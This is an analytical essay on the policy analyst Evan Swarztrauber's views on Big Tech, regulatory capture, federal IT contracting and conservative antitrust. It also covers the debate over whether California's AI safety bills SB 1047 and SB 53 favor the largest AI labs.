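# Evan Swarztrauber on Big Tech Power, Regulatory Capture and AI

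## Who Evan Swarztrauber is and what his argument is about

Evan Swarztrauber is an American technology and telecommunications policy analyst. He advised two members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting, telephone and internet networks, and later became a think-tank fellow and podcast host in Washington. He writes from the political right, and much of his work concerns Big Tech, chiefly Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. In his signed pieces, he often complains that government helps very large technology companies through outdated rules or careless purchasing.

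Similar complaints are now common in debates over AI policy. Critics of AI safety laws say they would burden startups as well as the giants that lawmakers have in mind. Critics of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, see it as a favor to the industry. Swarztrauber covered both debates and the antitrust cases against the platforms as an interviewer, so in many of these conversations other people make most of the arguments.

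### From TechFreedom to the FCC and FAI

Swarztrauber came to policy through communications. His 2017 SXSW speaker page, *Evan Swarztrauber*, lists a degree in political communication with a minor in journalism, and an earlier job as a staffer to the chairman of the New York State Assembly's health committee. By 2017 he was communications director at TechFreedom, a free-market technology think tank, and host of its Tech Policy Podcast.

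From there he went to the FCC as a policy adviser to Ajit Pai, its chairman in the first Trump administration, and to Brendan Carr, then a commissioner and since 2025 the chairman. He worked there during the fight over net neutrality, the rules against internet providers favoring some traffic over other traffic. After the FCC, according to his biography at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), he was a senior vice president at AxAdvocacy, a public affairs agency, and then founded CorePoint Strategies, a consultancy on technology and telecoms policy. The biography doesn't name any of CorePoint's clients, so it is unclear whether any of them has a stake in the disputes he writes about. The question is fair because broadcasters and broadband companies would gain from several of the changes he has asked the FCC to make.

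The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) listed Swarztrauber as a senior fellow on broadband and telecom policy, though his podcast, *The Dynamist*, covers a wider range of topics. FAI is a right-of-center nonprofit that began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later became the Lincoln Network, and now has its main offices in Washington. It describes its purpose as a "far tighter coupling between innovators and policymakers", and works on AI, energy, defense, science, education and telecoms. In early 2026 two of its staff filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, one of the leading AI labs, in a dispute with the Department of War over exclusion from federal contracts, so FAI is not simply an opponent of the AI industry.

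Swarztrauber has most likely moved from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) to the Digital Progress Institute, a bipartisan think tank on technology and telecoms, and FAI's podcast *The Dynamist* has most likely stopped. In December 2025 The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, billed him as a non-resident senior fellow at FAI, and the newest episode of *The Dynamist* is dated 23 December 2025. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026) then announced a new podcast, *The Frontier*, hosted by the foundation's general counsel, Tim Hwang, and covered the other shows without mentioning Swarztrauber or *The Dynamist*. A byline that was online by August 2026 lists him as a senior fellow at the Digital Progress Institute and doesn't mention FAI.

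The influence of Swarztrauber's time at the FCC is clearest in a 2025 filing. The agency, now led by Carr, had opened a proceeding titled "Delete, Delete, Delete" to ask the public which of its rules to scrap. Swarztrauber and Luke Hogg, director of technology policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), replied with the foundation's *Eliminating Regulatory Burdens at the FCC* (2025), which quotes Carr three times to support its case. Most of the filing proposes ordinary deregulation, such as fewer permitting reviews for new networks, an end to cable television's duty to lease channels to outsiders, and fewer outage reports. It discusses Big Tech in the part on broadcasting.

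Federal rules bar any company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39 percent of American households, and they limit how many stations a company may own in a single market. Swarztrauber and Hogg trace the ownership limits to the 1940s, when broadcasters dominated communications. They argue that the FCC has kept the limits by pretending that broadcasters compete only with each other. Google and Meta sell advertising to the same local businesses but face no audience cap. In their filing, they cite an estimate that digital advertising would take 71 percent of local ad spending in 2024. They put the combined market value of broadcast television at around $40 billion, against $1.4 trillion for Meta, the smallest of the five Big Tech companies. They write that letting station groups merge would "at least give them a fighting chance".

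This is a persuasive account of unequal treatment, but it does not show that the platforms helped cause the inequality, and they can't have shaped rules that predate them by half a century. The proposed repeal would also benefit the largest station groups, an objection Swarztrauber seems aware of in his later writing. In *Newsmax's Curious Defense of Legacy Broadcast Regulation*, he still wants the national cap gone, but he wants the FCC and the Justice Department to keep reviewing individual mergers, with broadcasters having to prove their case, so the government could still stop a particular deal. He objects to a fixed limit that rules out this analysis beforehand.

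### Regulatory capture and how it happens

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads to regulation that serves the industry, or its largest firms, at the public's expense. A benefit to big companies doesn't prove capture. A hygiene rule, for example, may cost a small bakery more per loaf than a large one and still prevent much food poisoning. Anyone who alleges capture has to show that the rule harms the public and connect it to the industry's actions.

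The most familiar way for an industry to do this is to lobby for rules that its rivals cannot afford. Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, audits and a reporting system whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. A $1 million compliance bill is 0.001% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion and 10% for one that takes in $10 million. An incumbent, meaning a firm already dominant in its market, can therefore benefit from a law that costs it money if the law costs challengers more relative to their revenue. The dispute over California's AI bills is largely about this difference in relative cost.

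Influence can also come through expertise. A regulator that cannot test a complicated product has to ask the people who make it how it works, what could go wrong and what a reasonable standard would be. Nobody needs to bribe anybody. Officials who hear about a problem only from the industry tend to see it as the industry does, and the traffic of staff between agencies, lobbying shops and consultancies helps the process along. (Swarztrauber's own path from the FCC to a public affairs agency and a consultancy is a common one in Washington.)

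Capture can also occur when the government is a customer. An agency that runs its payroll or medical records on one supplier's software may find that leaving costs more than staying, however bad the product. The supplier can then raise prices or neglect the work without losing the account. Strictly speaking, this is a purchasing failure that need not involve regulation, but the result is similar, because public bodies make decisions that suit a company they depend on. This is the form of capture that Swarztrauber has described most fully under his own name.

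### Federal IT as a case of lock-in

Swarztrauber and Hogg (2025), in *The $100 Billion Question Nobody’s Asking*, argue that the federal government gets very little for the more than $100 billion a year it spends on information technology. They call the arrangement "a masterclass in institutional capture". The Department of Veterans Affairs has spent $16 billion on a new electronic health records system, which is projected to cost up to $50 billion, and appointment scheduling still doesn't work. The Pentagon gave up on several overhauls of its personnel systems after spending more than a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on them. The Department of Homeland Security has been modernizing its own for 20 years.

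Their explanation starts with agencies' weaknesses as buyers. Agencies fear disruption, employ few people who understand software, and buy it through a process designed for commodities. Suppliers such as Oracle and SAP, they argue, have built businesses on those weaknesses. An agency takes on a large suite of programs to run its finances or personnel. The licensing terms are so intricate that officials cannot be sure whether new hardware or a move to cloud computing would breach them, and they fear that any change will trigger a vendor audit and a demand for millions in extra fees. So they change nothing, while the vendor collects maintenance and support fees and occasionally sells a "modernization" that often carries the old problems over to a newer platform. The upkeep uses up money that might have paid for a replacement, or for staff who could manage one, and the agency renews the contract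 when it expires.

The article's general picture is well supported. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal spending for Congress, also puts annual federal IT spending above $100 billion. It added federal IT management to its list of high-risk problems in 2015 and has kept it there. One of the article's most striking figures is less reliable. Swarztrauber and Hogg write that agencies spend 80 percent of their IT budgets "maintaining obsolete legacy systems". The description of a *Dynamist* episode on the same subject, from two weeks earlier, says that about 80 percent goes to operating and maintaining systems, "many of which are long outdated and obsolete". This is a smaller claim. Even good systems cost money to run, so the 80 percent figure doesn't show how much of the spending is waste.

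The charge against the vendors is harder to assess. The article mentions that Oracle settled two overcharging cases under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and presents the company's confusing licensing terms as its next step. It names no agency that faced a punitive audit. Nor does it say which companies built the failed systems at Veterans Affairs, the Pentagon or Homeland Security, so a reader can't tell from those examples whether the vendors or the agencies caused the failures. The article does show that vendors have a motive, since they earn more from customers who cannot leave, but it doesn't show that they caused the failures. And although the headline refers to "Big Tech contracts", the article accuses Oracle and SAP, older suppliers of business software, and none of the five companies usually meant by the term.

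Swarztrauber hosted Hogg and Dan Lips, another FAI fellow, on the podcast on 2 December 2025, and there the blame was split more evenly between agencies and vendors. According to the episode description, agencies don't understand their software and have failed to keep track of what they bought, while vendors "often deliberately make it difficult" to switch. This explanation of why reform keeps failing relies less on the idea of capture and fits the evidence better.

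The article's remedies are meant to reduce the dependence it describes. The first is a bill, the Strengthening Agency Management and Oversight of Software Assets Act (SAMOSA), which would make agencies fully inventory their software and get independent assessments of their licenses. Agencies that know what they own and what their contracts allow have less to fear from an audit. The second is the Trump administration's order to consolidate common purchases in the General Services Administration, the government's central buying office. The article also calls for more open-source software, which anyone may run and modify without paying a license fee. It cites agencies that already use the open-source database PostgreSQL and the Census Bureau, which built important systems for the 2020 count on open-source software. Because someone has to run such software, the article recommends that the government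 hire and keep its own engineers, and fund digital systems as it funds highways and power grids.

That last demand is very different from "Delete, Delete, Delete". Swarztrauber and Hogg ask government to do less at the FCC, but in federal IT they want it to become more competent, with steady money and in-house skill, and they cite Estonia and Britain's Government Digital Service as models. The positions are compatible if one thinks that suppliers can easily exploit a weak state, which is roughly what the article argues. But Congress already set up a fund to replace old federal systems in December 2017, and nearly nine years later GAO still has IT on its high-risk list. The inventories and license reviews therefore look like the more useful part of the program, since they address gaps in what agencies know.

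### Telling his views from his guests'

The article and the FCC filing are reliable evidence of what Swarztrauber thinks, though Hogg also signed both. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Dynamist* is less reliable evidence of his views. When it staged a debate on whether TikTok should leave its Chinese parent company or face a ban, he moderated between four guests, and the billing doesn't indicate which side he took. In October 2025, two executives of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz came on to argue that lawmakers should regulate the misuse of AI but not its development. That is the argument of a firm that invests in startups, and the booking shows only that Swarztrauber thought it worth most of an hour.

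His choice of questions reveals something about his views. The description of an episode on children and smartphones, in the longer list at Play Podcasts' *The Dynamist*, asks whether the worry is a moral panic or whether "we" are "letting Big Tech conduct a massive unregulated experiment on our children's brains". A host who was sure it was a moral panic would probably have worded the question differently. But the descriptions are unsigned and refer to him in the third person, so the wording may be a colleague's. He also didn't host every episode, as two other people conducted the interviews in the one on the FCC's "Space Month".

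His employers' positions are also a poor guide to his own, because they conflict. The Universal Service Fund pays for rural broadband and internet access in schools with money from a charge on phone bills. Moreno (2022) reported in *TechFreedom Tells FCC To Keep Big Tech Out Of USF* that TechFreedom, some years after Swarztrauber worked there, told the FCC that the agency had no power to make Big Tech contribute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Universal Service Fund Working Group Request for Comment* (2023) asked Congress to give the agency such a power, through a charge on cloud computing. Someone at the foundation wrote it in the first person, but the page names no author, so attributing it to Swarztrauber would be a guess.

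Swarztrauber explains his own views at greater length when he is interviewed. In September 2025, *The Dynamist* reran his appearance on *Moment of Truth*, a podcast hosted by Nick Solheim, who runs the conservative group American Moment. He drew on his time at the FCC to discuss how the right's thinking on technology companies had changed, and whether its new support for antitrust enforcement was based on principle or expedience.

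## The conservative case for antitrust against Big Tech

Solheim and Swarztrauber talked for almost an hour. The description of Moment of Truth's *Anti-Trust In The AI Age (ft. Evan Swarztrauber)* lists the "net neutrality frenzy" at the FCC, Google's monopoly in search, and the removal of the social network Parler among their topics. Neither that description nor the notes to the 2025 rerun, *Tech Politics in the AI Age w/Nick Solheim*, give Swarztrauber's answer to the question of principle or expedience. In his signed writing on antitrust, he relies on narrower arguments than many conservatives who want the same lawsuits.

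Parler was a rival to Twitter that appealed mostly to conservatives. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, suspended Parler's account, which took the site offline for a time. Parler sued Amazon under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, claiming it had acted to protect Twitter from competition. As Reason pointed out, it was unclear why Amazon would want to do that. Three companies can also drop the same unpopular customer without agreeing to do so, so the episode made a poor antitrust case. But conservatives were alarmed that Parler could disappear after so few companies refused to serve it.

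The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, quickly changed its position on using antitrust against Big Tech. In December 2020, its analysts Bakst and Beaumont-Smith (2020) agreed in *A Conservative Guide to the Antitrust and Big Tech Debate* that platforms stifle some conservative speech, but called antitrust "the wrong tool". Fourteen months later, Heritage published a road map, *Combating Big Tech's Totalitarianism*, in which Frederick (2022) proposed applying and modernizing antitrust law. The same month, Heritage's president, Roberts (2022), called Big Tech "an enemy of the American people" in *It's Time To Win the War Against Big Tech*. Markets had changed little, so politics probably explains the quick shift. But some of the right's interest in antitrust predated it. The Justice Department under Trump had sued Google over search in October 2020, before Parler went offline.

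### The free-market position and the new right's answer

The older conservative position starts from the consumer welfare standard, under which courts judge business conduct by its harm to consumers, mainly through price, output and quality. Robert Bork and other Chicago School scholars promoted it in opposition to antitrust law that had often protected small companies from more efficient ones. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Antitrust Populism and the Conservative Movement* recounts Antonin Scalia joking at his 1986 Supreme Court confirmation hearing that the antitrust law of his student days "did not make any sense". The consumer welfare standard gave judges something to measure, and it meant that even an enormous company could be lawful if its customers were better off.

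Defenders of the consumer welfare standard also argue that high profits attract rivals, so a monopoly that serves people badly tends not to last, whereas a mistaken court order can damage a good product for years. They add that governments, unlike search companies, can fine or jail people. In *Big Tech Antitrust* (2022), the Cato Institute therefore urges enforcers to keep to the consumer welfare standard and calls antitrust laws inappropriate for concerns such as privacy, national security and free speech.

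The new right, the current of American conservatism that distrusts concentrated corporate power and accepts state action against it, disputes both beliefs. It argues that markets have failed to correct themselves. The show notes to American Compass' *Policing Monopolies with Gail Slater* point to growing concentration in housing, health care and technology. These conservatives also worry about private power much as they do about state power. Meador, in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative*, counts "a deep aversion to concentrated power" among conservatism's basic values. Gail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from March 2025, applied this concern to speech. She warned that a person could easily be "disappeared from the internet" if only a handful of firms decided what people could see. The Blaze's *Congress has the power to crush Big Tech's app monopoly* quotes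 her remark with approval.

The new right answers people who fear a stronger state by saying that antitrust is law enforcement, not regulation. Regulators write rules that bind a whole industry in advance, while antitrust enforcers have to persuade a judge that a particular company broke an existing law. Slater's phrase for the job was "cop on the beat", according to the description of her interview in UnHerd's *MAGA's ideological antitrust battle* (2025).

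Libertarians have good answers to this argument. Josh Withrow, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, says in its *Tech tariffs?* that conservatives have borrowed a "fundamentally progressive idea" when they treat private power as equal to government power. The First Amendment restrains only the government, and RealClearMarkets' *Contra the DOJ, America Doesn't Want to Break Up With Google* (2025) says it leaves Google as free as a hotel to decide what happens on its premises. If officials use antitrust to change what platforms carry, the state is steering private speech, which conservatives used to warn against. In the Ayn Rand Institute's *Why Trump's Antitrust Has No "Monopoly" on Moral Corruption*, Ben Bayer and Robertas Bakula go further and call antitrust law non-objective, which would mean that no administration can keep politics out of it. Competition may also limit Big Tech's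 power without antitrust action. Reason's *Google's Industry Dominance Isn't Unprecedented and It Isn't Forever* (2025) credits ChatGPT and other new products, not the lawsuit, with changing Google's position while the case moved slowly through the courts.

The new right's reply is strongest on competition. According to the same Reason article, no sum of money could have persuaded phone makers to choose another default search engine, because customers would have objected. If so, it is hard to see why Google paid Apple, phone makers and others more than $26 billion for default placement in 2021, a figure disclosed at trial. A judge weighed that evidence and found that Google had broken the law, so "law enforcement" is a fair description of that case.

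The reply mostly fails on speech. A breakup gives nobody a right to post, and smaller companies may moderate as strictly as large ones. Apple, Google and Amazon compete in several markets, yet all three dropped Parler within days. More app stores would have helped Parler only if one had carried it. The worry about state power also grows when enforcers name speech as a goal, as Slater did.

Swarztrauber has raised this worry without resolving it. In May 2026 he started a new podcast for the Digital Progress Institute, with Carr, his former boss, as the first guest. The episode notes (Swarztrauber 2026, *The Center Edge*) describe an FCC that uses its power to win commitments on jobs and manufacturing. According to the notes, supporters see this as a correction to the party's "free market absolutism", while critics see "coercion and interference in the market".

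### The case Swarztrauber has signed

In February 2025 Swarztrauber led the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter in Support of Gail Slater's Nomination* (2025). The 13 other signers included Solheim, the vice president of Heritage's lobbying arm, and Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group that usually works with the left. The signers complain that Google used exclusive contracts to monopolize search, and that its hold on advertising technology raised ad prices and cut publishers' income, "harms that are passed onto consumers". They also accuse Apple of extracting monopoly rents from app developers. Nothing in the letter concerns censorship. A defender of the consumer welfare standard might dispute the letter's factual claims but could hardly object to this kind of argument.

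*Big Tech Says These Bills Will Break the Internet* (Swarztrauber, August 2026), his fullest statement of the conservative case for antitrust, backs two bills before Congress. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) would stop the largest platforms from unfairly favoring their own services and from using the data of businesses that depend on them to compete against those businesses. Amazon could still sell its own batteries, for example, but couldn't use confidential sales data to copy a successful product and then rank its version higher. The Open App Markets Act would allow competing app stores and let developers use their own billing systems.

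His evidence again concerns prices and choice. He writes that documents unsealed in California's case against Amazon "appear to show" that the company pressed vendors to get rival retailers to raise their prices, so that Amazon wouldn't have to match lower ones. If the court accepts that reading, this is a harm that even Bork's followers should want to stop. He also compares Apple's commission of up to 30 percent with card processing fees, which are about a tenth as high. That comparison is weaker because an app store does more than process payments.

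This article doesn't discuss speech either, which separates Swarztrauber from some prominent allies. In *Break Up Big Tech Behemoths to Reclaim American Freedom*, Hawley wants antitrust enforced "to the hilt" and ties it to the censorship of Americans. In *Bipartisan Consensus on Big Tech*, Alford (2022) describes another Republican senator, Mike Lee, as loyal to traditional antitrust principles but willing to apply them to platforms. Judging by what he has signed, Swarztrauber is closer to Lee, so the libertarian argument about the First Amendment largely does not apply to his position.

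The bills would go beyond enforcing an old law and set new rules for a handful of companies. The Washington Examiner's *When rare bipartisanship threatens US tech leadership* (2026) likens AICOA to the European Union's Digital Markets Act and warns that it would police ordinary practices that mostly benefit consumers. Swarztrauber answers that, for the core provisions, the government would have to prove in federal court that the conduct materially harms competition, and that companies could offer privacy and security as defenses. He worked for the FCC chairman who repealed the net neutrality rules, and he now wants a rule against platforms favoring their own services. Those positions are awkward to reconcile, but the requirement to prove harm in court makes AICOA less sweeping than the net neutrality rules, which banned blocking and throttling outright.

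Most of the article is about the industry's warnings that such laws would end two-day shipping or break Google Maps. Swarztrauber wants senators to ask the chief executives under oath whether they would really make those changes. He has a good point that no company would shut down a service as lucrative as Amazon Prime over a rule against discrimination. Small losses are more likely, and he grants that intervention "isn't costless". After the European law took effect in 2024, Google removed some links from its search results to Maps.

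### What "America First" antitrust kept from the Biden years

Swarztrauber's 2025 interviews covered antitrust policy under two successive administrations. In April he interviewed Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden. The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. He interviewed Mark Meador, a new Republican FTC commissioner, in May and Slater in July.

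In its description of the Khan episode, the Foundation for American Innovation calls her cases against Microsoft, Amazon and Meta a "fundamental break" with decades of antitrust thinking and notes her unlikely supporters, from Elizabeth Warren to JD Vance. Trump's FTC inherited the cases just as Big Tech chief executives were seeking favor at the White House. In its description of the Meador episode, the foundation says that after the Biden administration's campaign against mergers, many financiers hoped Trump would return to a hands-off policy, but they had "been in for disappointment".

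Slater called her approach "America First Antitrust". The description of her interview places it between the laissez-faire of the Chicago School and the "aggressive posture" of her predecessors. She kept the suits against Google and Apple, and the view that a dominant company can harm the country even when its products are popular. She rejected the Biden enforcers' general suspicion of mergers, and said in the UnHerd interview that she wanted to avoid "stifling benign deals". She also presented herself as a conventional lawyer. The Blaze's *America First antitrust isn't socialism* quotes her support for the original meaning of the statutes and for binding precedent, and concludes that she hadn't rejected the consumer welfare standard.

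The two administrations differed less on Big Tech than their rhetoric suggests. Much of the continuity was in the lawsuits, and the letter for Slater credits the first Trump administration with starting them. The administrations were supposed to differ more on mergers, which is where Slater ran into trouble.

### How the cases and Slater's tenure ended

The courts gave the movement less than it wanted. The Justice Department asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he declined, though he barred exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. In November Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The Technology Policy Institute's *After Google and Meta* (2026) describes the two rulings as a disappointment for advocates of aggressive enforcement. Google did lose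 a second case, over advertising technology, in April 2025.

Boasberg found that Meta no longer held a monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Free-market writers can reasonably see this as a market correcting itself. Enforcers can answer that the FTC sued years after Meta's purchases, when nobody could say what Instagram would have become on its own. The Google search case was still on appeal in February 2026, when the House Democrats Raskin and Nadler (2026) wrote to the attorney general about the state of the Antitrust Division. Suits against Apple and Amazon were still active in August, according to Swarztrauber.

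By then Slater had gone. Her division had sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion because, as the Associated Press (2026) reported, the deal would leave two companies in control of 70 percent of the market. The department then settled. Two of Slater's senior lawyers, Roger Alford and Bill Rinner, opposed the settlement, and the department fired them in July 2025 for "insubordination". FGS Global's *Power Struggle at DOJ* (2026) reports that Alford accused the department of basing decisions on whether a request came "from a MAGA friend". It also reports a later dispute over a merger of the two largest American real estate firms. The merger closed without the longer review that Slater reportedly wanted.

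She announced her exit on 12 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Chief's Exit Shakes Up Private Litigants, States* (2026) reports that the White House had asked for her resignation weeks before the trial of the ticketing company Live Nation. Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) describes a series of disputes she lost to officials who wanted lighter enforcement. She later joined American Compass, the new-right think tank whose executive director had signed Swarztrauber's letter.

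Her fall helps answer the question that Solheim and Swarztrauber discussed. The people who signed the letter came from groups that had little to gain from friendly relations with Google, and several have kept arguing for enforcement. The administration's commitment was weaker, at least on mergers. Libertarians had warned that politics would drive antitrust, and if Alford is right, it did, although it made enforcement more lenient. His account also resembles regulatory capture more closely than anything in the suits against the platforms, because he describes companies getting better treatment through their access to officials.

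### From the platforms to AI

The letter for Slater named AI as a market where antitrust should protect competition. In *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them*, Corrigan (2025), an analyst at Georgetown University, explains how dominance in older markets could carry over to AI. Training and running a large model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which most startups rent from the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those companies also hold data from their other products and control many of the phones, browsers and office programs through which people would find a new AI tool. A startup may therefore have to rent computing power from a competitor and reach customers through that same competitor.

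The large companies have also bought into possible challengers. Corrigan writes that they used their computing infrastructure to gain stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and absorbed other startups through acquisitions and "acquihires", in which a company hires a startup's key people instead of buying the business. Swarztrauber discussed this with the Business Insider journalist Adam Rogers in an episode of *The Dynamist*. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the episode's subject as "whether Big Tech firms are co-opting startups to block competition", but does not state his conclusion.

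A cloud company's investment in an AI lab can weaken competition or strengthen it. A lab that depends on its investor's servers has reason not to attack that investor's main business, and the investor profits even if the lab wins. But such investments also fund challengers that might not otherwise exist. OpenAI, for example, became a serious threat to Google with Microsoft's backing. To prove that these investments block competition, an enforcer would need evidence beyond ownership, such as exclusive terms or a cloud company's denial of capacity to its partner's rivals.

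The new right's suspicion now extends beyond the five platform companies to Nvidia, which designs the chips most used for advanced AI. In September 2025 Swarztrauber interviewed Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, about Nvidia, and the episode notes link to an article by Cass on the company's "potential antitrust problems".

Withrow replies that the economies of scale that made these companies large also put them at the front of AI research. The industry group NetChoice adds in *Trading Innovation for Control* that the case against Google could hand leadership in technology to China. Slater and the signers of the letter drew the opposite conclusion, that competition at home would keep America ahead. Corrigan cites DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that found more efficient methods when American export controls limited its access to computing power. One example doesn't show that breaking up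 an American company would have the same effect. Swarztrauber has since become wary of this style of argument. When he introduced The Center Edge, he said that claims of the form "China wins and America loses" are "almost always exaggerated".

Antitrust suits are also slow. The Google search case took almost five years to reach a remedy, a long time in AI. Corrigan therefore wants measures that work in advance, including easier movement between cloud providers, a public cloud, and limits on self-preferencing. AICOA would provide something like the last of these if a platform unfairly favored its own AI assistant over a rival's. ProMarket's *Big Tech* says the AI industry has instead asked for an antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate their own rules.

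## California's AI safety bills and whether they favor the largest labs

In California, the argument was over whether a new AI law would unintentionally strengthen companies that already dominate their markets. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote two bills on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a much milder one, SB 53, a year later. Swarztrauber covered both on *The Dynamist*, mostly with guests who were critical of them.

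### What the two bills required

SB 1047 applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. The bill's text, listed in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

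The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) keeps the figure of 10^26 operations but replaces the price test with one based on developers' revenue. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; all covered developers publish a report with each new model |
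| Shutdown | Be able to halt training and every copy the developer controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, rising to 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

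SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a lab had been careful enough. SB 53 instead requires a large lab to explain how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and then to do what it said it would. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Neither bill exempts open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that others can run and change them. SB 1047 extended the original developer's duty of care to copies of its model, including copies that other people had combined with their own software. The clause on fine-tuned copies is oddly worded and, read literally, covers only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, but the developer's safety plan still had to address every kind of modification. The shutdown duty covered only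 copies the developer controlled, so Meta, for example, wouldn't have had to recall weights people had already downloaded. But it would have had to consider beforehand what others might do with them, and the attorney general could have sued for damages if Meta had been careless and serious harm followed.

Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it and requires the same report as any other deployment. The law does not penalize a developer for harm caused by someone else's modified copy of its model, and its language on securing weights covers only "unreleased" weights.

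### How Swarztrauber framed the bills

The first episode, The Dynamist's *California Comes for AI w/ Brian Chau & Dean Ball* (2024), came out that May. Chau ran Alliance for the Future, which campaigned against SB 1047, and Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. According to the episode description, opponents feared that the bill's burdens would "advantage incumbent players over smaller and open-source developers". The description also included a sentence on supporters' concerns about catastrophic risk and linked to an essay by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, but neither guest represented the bill's supporters.

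After the veto, Ball returned to The Dynamist with Sam Hammond, senior economist at FAI, for *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024). The episode's description presents the bill as a contest of interests and raises the question of who "holds sway in emerging AI politics". In October 2025, the guests were Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Dynamist then called SB 53 "significantly narrower" than its predecessor, but said that advocates for "Little Tech", the startups' name for themselves as a political interest, still worried about being covered by it.

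None of these descriptions gives Swarztrauber's own verdict on either bill. The closest is the description of a March 2025 episode, which he probably wrote, since it introduces the guests as "joining me." It mentions that AI executives "face criticism" for perhaps exaggerating what their systems can do in order to attract investors and win rules that protect their market positions, but it presents this as other people's criticism.

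His colleagues at FAI approach AI risk differently. Ball, by then a non-resident fellow there, was a prominent critic of SB 1047. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that nobody yet knows enough about the technology to govern it well, and that early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement. He would rather regulate companies than models above a compute threshold. Hammond made his guest appearance in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had helped sponsor SB 1047 through its lobbying arm. They discussed Hendrycks's strategy for superintelligence, which treats advanced AI as a national security danger. The discussion doesn't show whether Hammond would have supported the bill, but it suggests that he doesn't dismiss catastrophic risk as a marketing trick.

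### How a safety law could entrench the big labs

The argument that safety laws entrench the largest labs begins with the fixed costs of compliance. A hypothetical law that costs every developer $2 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a lab that brings in $10 billion and 10% from a startup that brings in $20 million.

If the law exempted every company with revenue below $500 million, the startup would pay nothing. The hardest-hit company would be one just over the threshold, which would pay 0.4% of its revenue and still be at a small disadvantage against the big lab. SB 53 works roughly like this, although its exemption is partial. A small company that trains a frontier model still has to publish a basic report, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. If that cost $100,000 a year, the startup in the example would pay 0.5% of its revenue.

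SB 1047 had no revenue test. A startup with $20 million in revenue that spent $100 million of investors' money on training would have paid $2 million, or 10% of its revenue. For a company funded mainly by investors, though, the training budget is probably the fairer comparison, and $2 million is 2% of that. Developers that spent less than $100 million on training would have paid nothing. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz told them that the bill "does not apply to you, at all", apart from some whistleblower protections.

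The argument about open models is harder to answer with an exemption. A company that sells access to a model can charge users for the legal risk, but one that gives the weights away earns little from a stranger's use of them. Under SB 1047 it might have faced a lawsuit over that use, and even a modest risk could persuade it not to publish. Companies that can spend $100 million on a model can protect their own interests, but many startups build on the models those companies give away. The $100 million threshold would have spared those startups the paperwork without protecting their supply of free models.

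Incumbents can also gain by influencing the standards. The R Street Institute applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. In the standard example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it helps their business. On this view, safety advocates can be sincere and still help the big labs.

SB 1047 could have favored the largest labs. A court could compare a developer's safety plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, so the richest labs might have set the standard for a newcomer. The bill's supervisory board seems less open to industry influence, since only one of its nine seats was for the AI industry and members could have no financial interest in a company they regulated. Under SB 53, each large lab writes its own framework,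 so there is less of a common standard to impose on others. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* suggests that startups may adopt similar practices anyway, as customers and investors come to expect them.

### Andreessen Horowitz's case against thresholds

Perault and Ramaswamy argued on the podcast that exemptions for Little Tech fail because they are based on the wrong measures, such as computing power and training cost. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has a commercial interest in the question, since a law that raises startups' costs lowers the value of its holdings.

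a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation between Perault and investing partner Guido Appenzeller, makes the case in more detail. Appenzeller calls any fixed compute threshold "a time bomb", because chips keep getting faster. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about a thousand times as many operations per second as the AI chips of a decade earlier. He adds that a few PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, so an expensive model doesn't always come from a large company.

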